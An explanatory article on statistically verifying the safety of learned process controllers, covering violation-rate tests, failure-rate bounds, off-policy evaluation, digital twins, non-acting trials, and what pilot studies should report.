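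Karg and colleagues compared four networks trained with different backoffs. They wanted to show that each controller's violation probability was at most 2% per run, with a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly concluding this. If they allowed three violations per controller, the formula required 1,388 runs of 60 seconds each. Allowing none would have required about 760 runs.

| Backoff | Runs without a violation | Fourth-worst run | Average pull | Result |
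|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 660 | 1.68 m too low | 227.5 kN | Fails |
| 2 m | 1,380 | 0.27 m too low | 226.0 kN | Fails |
| 4 m | 1,385 | 0.32 m to spare | 224.2 kN | Passes |
| 6 m | 1,387 | 1.82 m to spare | 222.2 kN | Passes |

The 4-meter backoff passed the test and reduced the average pull by only about 1.5%. The 2-meter backoff failed, but based on its scores, at most 2% of runs should go more than 0.27 meters below the limit, which might be tolerable for some purposes. It failed mainly because the test required such high confidence. Its eight violations would have been few enough to pass at 99.9% confidence.

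The team then tested the controller with the 4-meter backoff under three other probability distributions of winds, starting positions and kite properties, in case the assumed distribution was wrong. It had one, one and three violations in 1,388 runs, so it still passed. This is reassuring about moderate errors in the distribution, but the tests didn't change the equations for the kite's motion.

The network was meant to run on a cheap microcontroller that needs up to 63 milliseconds per decision. When Karg and colleagues added a 65-millisecond delay to the controller with the 6-meter backoff, violations rose from 1 to 14. They reported a rate of 0.86%, but 14 out of 1,388 is about 1.0%. Both figures are below 2%, but the original test allowed only three violations, so the delayed controller did not pass it.

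The 2% also applies only to a one-minute run, and the risk adds up over longer runs. For a batch reactor, engineers should therefore simulate whole batches.

### What these figures assume

Zhao and colleagues point out that a constant failure rate assumes a finished version of the system in unchanging conditions. Plants rarely stay the same for long. For example, suppose a heat exchanger loses 3% of its original capacity each year, and the controller copes until capacity falls below 88%. The plant then runs for four years without a violation before violations become frequent, and the record from those four years gives no warning of the change.

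A new feedstock changes the mix of situations. Suppose a plant ran for four years without a failure but used an impure feedstock for only 1% of that time, or about 350 hours. The upper limit on the failure rate with the impure feedstock is 3/350, or 0.0086 per hour. If the plant switches to it permanently, the limit rises from 0.75 failures a year to 75. The record sets no limit for a feedstock the plant has never used.

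Retraining creates a new policy, so strictly the count of hours starts again. A controller that retrains every day never accumulates more than 24 hours, which gives a limit of 0.125 failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper makes a similar point about software repairs, which can introduce faults worse than the old ones. Some of the earlier evidence can carry over if engineers have separate grounds for believing that the new version is no worse.

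The calculation also assumes that the hours are independent. If the main danger comes in the hottest week of the year, four clean years amount to four trials. The 95% upper limit on the chance of failure in the next hot week is then

1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that assuming independence can make conclusions far too optimistic as clean tests accumulate. For a sufficiently cautious assessor, more clean tests can eventually reduce confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reaches a similar result. A very long series of successes may mean that the system is reliable or that the tests are so alike that they repeat the same success.

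### Estimating a new policy from old data

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from records made under an old one. This is attractive for a dangerous plant because the new policy never has to act. The basic method gives each recorded action a weight:

weight = probability that the new policy takes the action / probability that the old policy took it

Suppose the old controller chose a high feed rate 80% of the time and a low one 20% of the time, at random, and the new one always chooses the low rate. Each recorded low-rate decision gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and each high-rate decision gets a weight of zero. Averaging the weighted results then gives an estimate of the immediate results of always choosing the low rate.

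Most plant controllers are deterministic, so they always take the same action in the same state. If the old controller always chose the high rate, the records contain no low-rate decisions to weight, no matter how many years they cover. Luo and colleagues' neural networks had a related problem when they learned from months of nearly constant settings.

Random exploration helps, but only to a limited extent, because the outcome of a batch depends on the whole series of actions. Suppose a new deterministic policy makes 600 decisions per batch, and the old policy had a 99% chance of taking the same action each time. The two would agree throughout a batch with probability 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.24%, so only two or three of 1,000 recorded batches would show what the new policy does from start to finish.

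Other methods fill gaps in the data with a learned model of the plant. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, warn that routine, rule-based control produces data with little variety, so estimates for a new policy can be badly wrong in situations the data do not cover. In one cautious approach they describe, the model ends the run with a penalty whenever the policy enters a situation the model cannot predict well. This discourages overconfidence but does not show what the plant would do in those situations.

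### Checks with a digital twin

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular plant that engineers keep up to date with data from the plant's sensors. In the system that Zhang and colleagues propose for data centers, several trained policies each suggest an action. The twin simulates each action, and the software corrects any that the twin predicts will break a limit, then picks the best one. An expert can review the choice before it reaches the equipment.

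Such a check can catch mistakes that the twin predicts correctly, including some that a test on past data would miss. But Zhang and colleagues' results are predictions from the twin, not measurements from a data center. In the twin of a real data center, the best policy used 4.09% less energy than the usual rules and stayed within the temperature and humidity limits throughout.

The twin's average errors were between 0.5% and 2.9% for six quantities, including power use and the temperature of the returning water. The six do not include the temperature or humidity of the air entering the servers, which the limits apply to.

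Small modeling errors can matter a great deal over a long run. One of the bounds Zhang and colleagues cite allows the predicted total reward to be wrong by up to

2γRα / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest reward per step and α measures the model's largest error in predicting the next state's probabilities. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and α = 0.01, this is 198, although the total reward can never exceed 100. A twin may be much more accurate than this worst case, but the proof does not show that it is.

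Twins are also useful for comparing controllers. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) presents a public test environment built from a twin of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. But if everyone tests on the same twin, its errors affect every result.

### Running the controller without letting it act

In a non-acting trial, the learned controller receives live readings and calculates its actions, but the existing controller keeps running the plant. Engineers can see, without risk to the plant, whether the learned controller responds in time, how it reacts to faulty sensors, and where its choices differ from those of experienced operators.

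The trial cannot show where the controller's own actions would lead. If the existing controller keeps a reactor at 35 °C, the learned one may propose slightly more cooling at every step. In service, the extra cooling might bring the vessel down to 25 °C, where reagent accumulates. The vessel never gets that cold in the trial, so 1,000 hours without an alarming proposal do not show that the learned controller would run the reactor safely for 1,000 hours.

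A non-acting trial is more informative for a safety filter. If the filter would have blocked an action that the existing controller then carried out, engineers can see what happened next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains why this is harder once a safeguard is active. After a self-driving car brakes, a safe outcome does not prove that it needed to brake. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not braked, usually in a simulator, and the answer depends on the model.

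After a trial in which the controller does not act, engineers can let it act for short periods under close supervision and lengthen these periods as evidence accumulates. Salako and Muhammad describe work that uses conservative Bayesian inference to decide how far each stage can go.

### Records protected by other safeguards

When alarms, operators and shutdown systems protect a plant, an accident-free record measures the performance of the whole system. Four years without an accident limit the accident rate to 0.75 a year. If the safeguards stop 99.9% of the controller's dangerous errors, the controller could still be making up to 750 such errors a year.

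The whole-system figure is the right one for judging whether the existing plant is safe. To decide whether to use the controller in another plant with weaker safeguards, or whether to remove an operator, the owner needs the controller's own error rate instead.

Counting interventions gives a closer estimate of that rate but not an exact one, because some interventions are unnecessary and some errors correct themselves before anyone intervenes. The number of interventions may also fall only because operators have come to trust the controller. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on the trend in how often human drivers take over from self-driving cars.

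### What a pilot should publish

To make the controller's error rate possible to estimate, a pilot should publish:

- The hours of direct control and the number of decisions, separately for each version of the policy.
- The conditions in which it ran, including feedstock, load, season, start-ups and restarts.
- How often a filter or fixed rule changed an action, with the proposed action, the action carried out and the readings at the time.
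- Every manual takeover, alarm and automatic shutdown, with its cause.
- The size and duration of each violation, and the closest approach to each limit in runs without one.
- For each intervention, whether it was necessary, and whether that judgment comes from observation or simulation.
- The same counts for the conventional controller under similar conditions.

The type of error matters as well as the number. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. In some cases, an assessor whose log recorded only "one failure" could regain confidence after more clean operation, but an assessor whose log also recorded the type could not. This was because a cautious assessor who knew the type could not rule out that good monitors almost never make that error. The less detailed log therefore led to a more optimistic conclusion, even though the method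 was meant to be conservative.

The full data give an estimate of the controller's serious error rate, which a report of no accidents would not. Suppose a pilot runs for 10,000 hours with no accidents and 40 interventions. Replaying the interventions in a simulator shows that 12 prevented a violation, 25 were unnecessary, and three remain unclear. If no violation got past the safeguards, the controller made between 12 and 15 serious errors, or about 11 to 13 a year. If all three unclear cases were errors, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 20 a year.

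The published results of a semi-batch reactor pilot should also include the cooling-failure calculation for every dose. Cooling may never fail during the pilot, but engineers can still count the batches in which a failure would have overheated the vessel. If they find none in 100 batches, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of such batches is about 3%.
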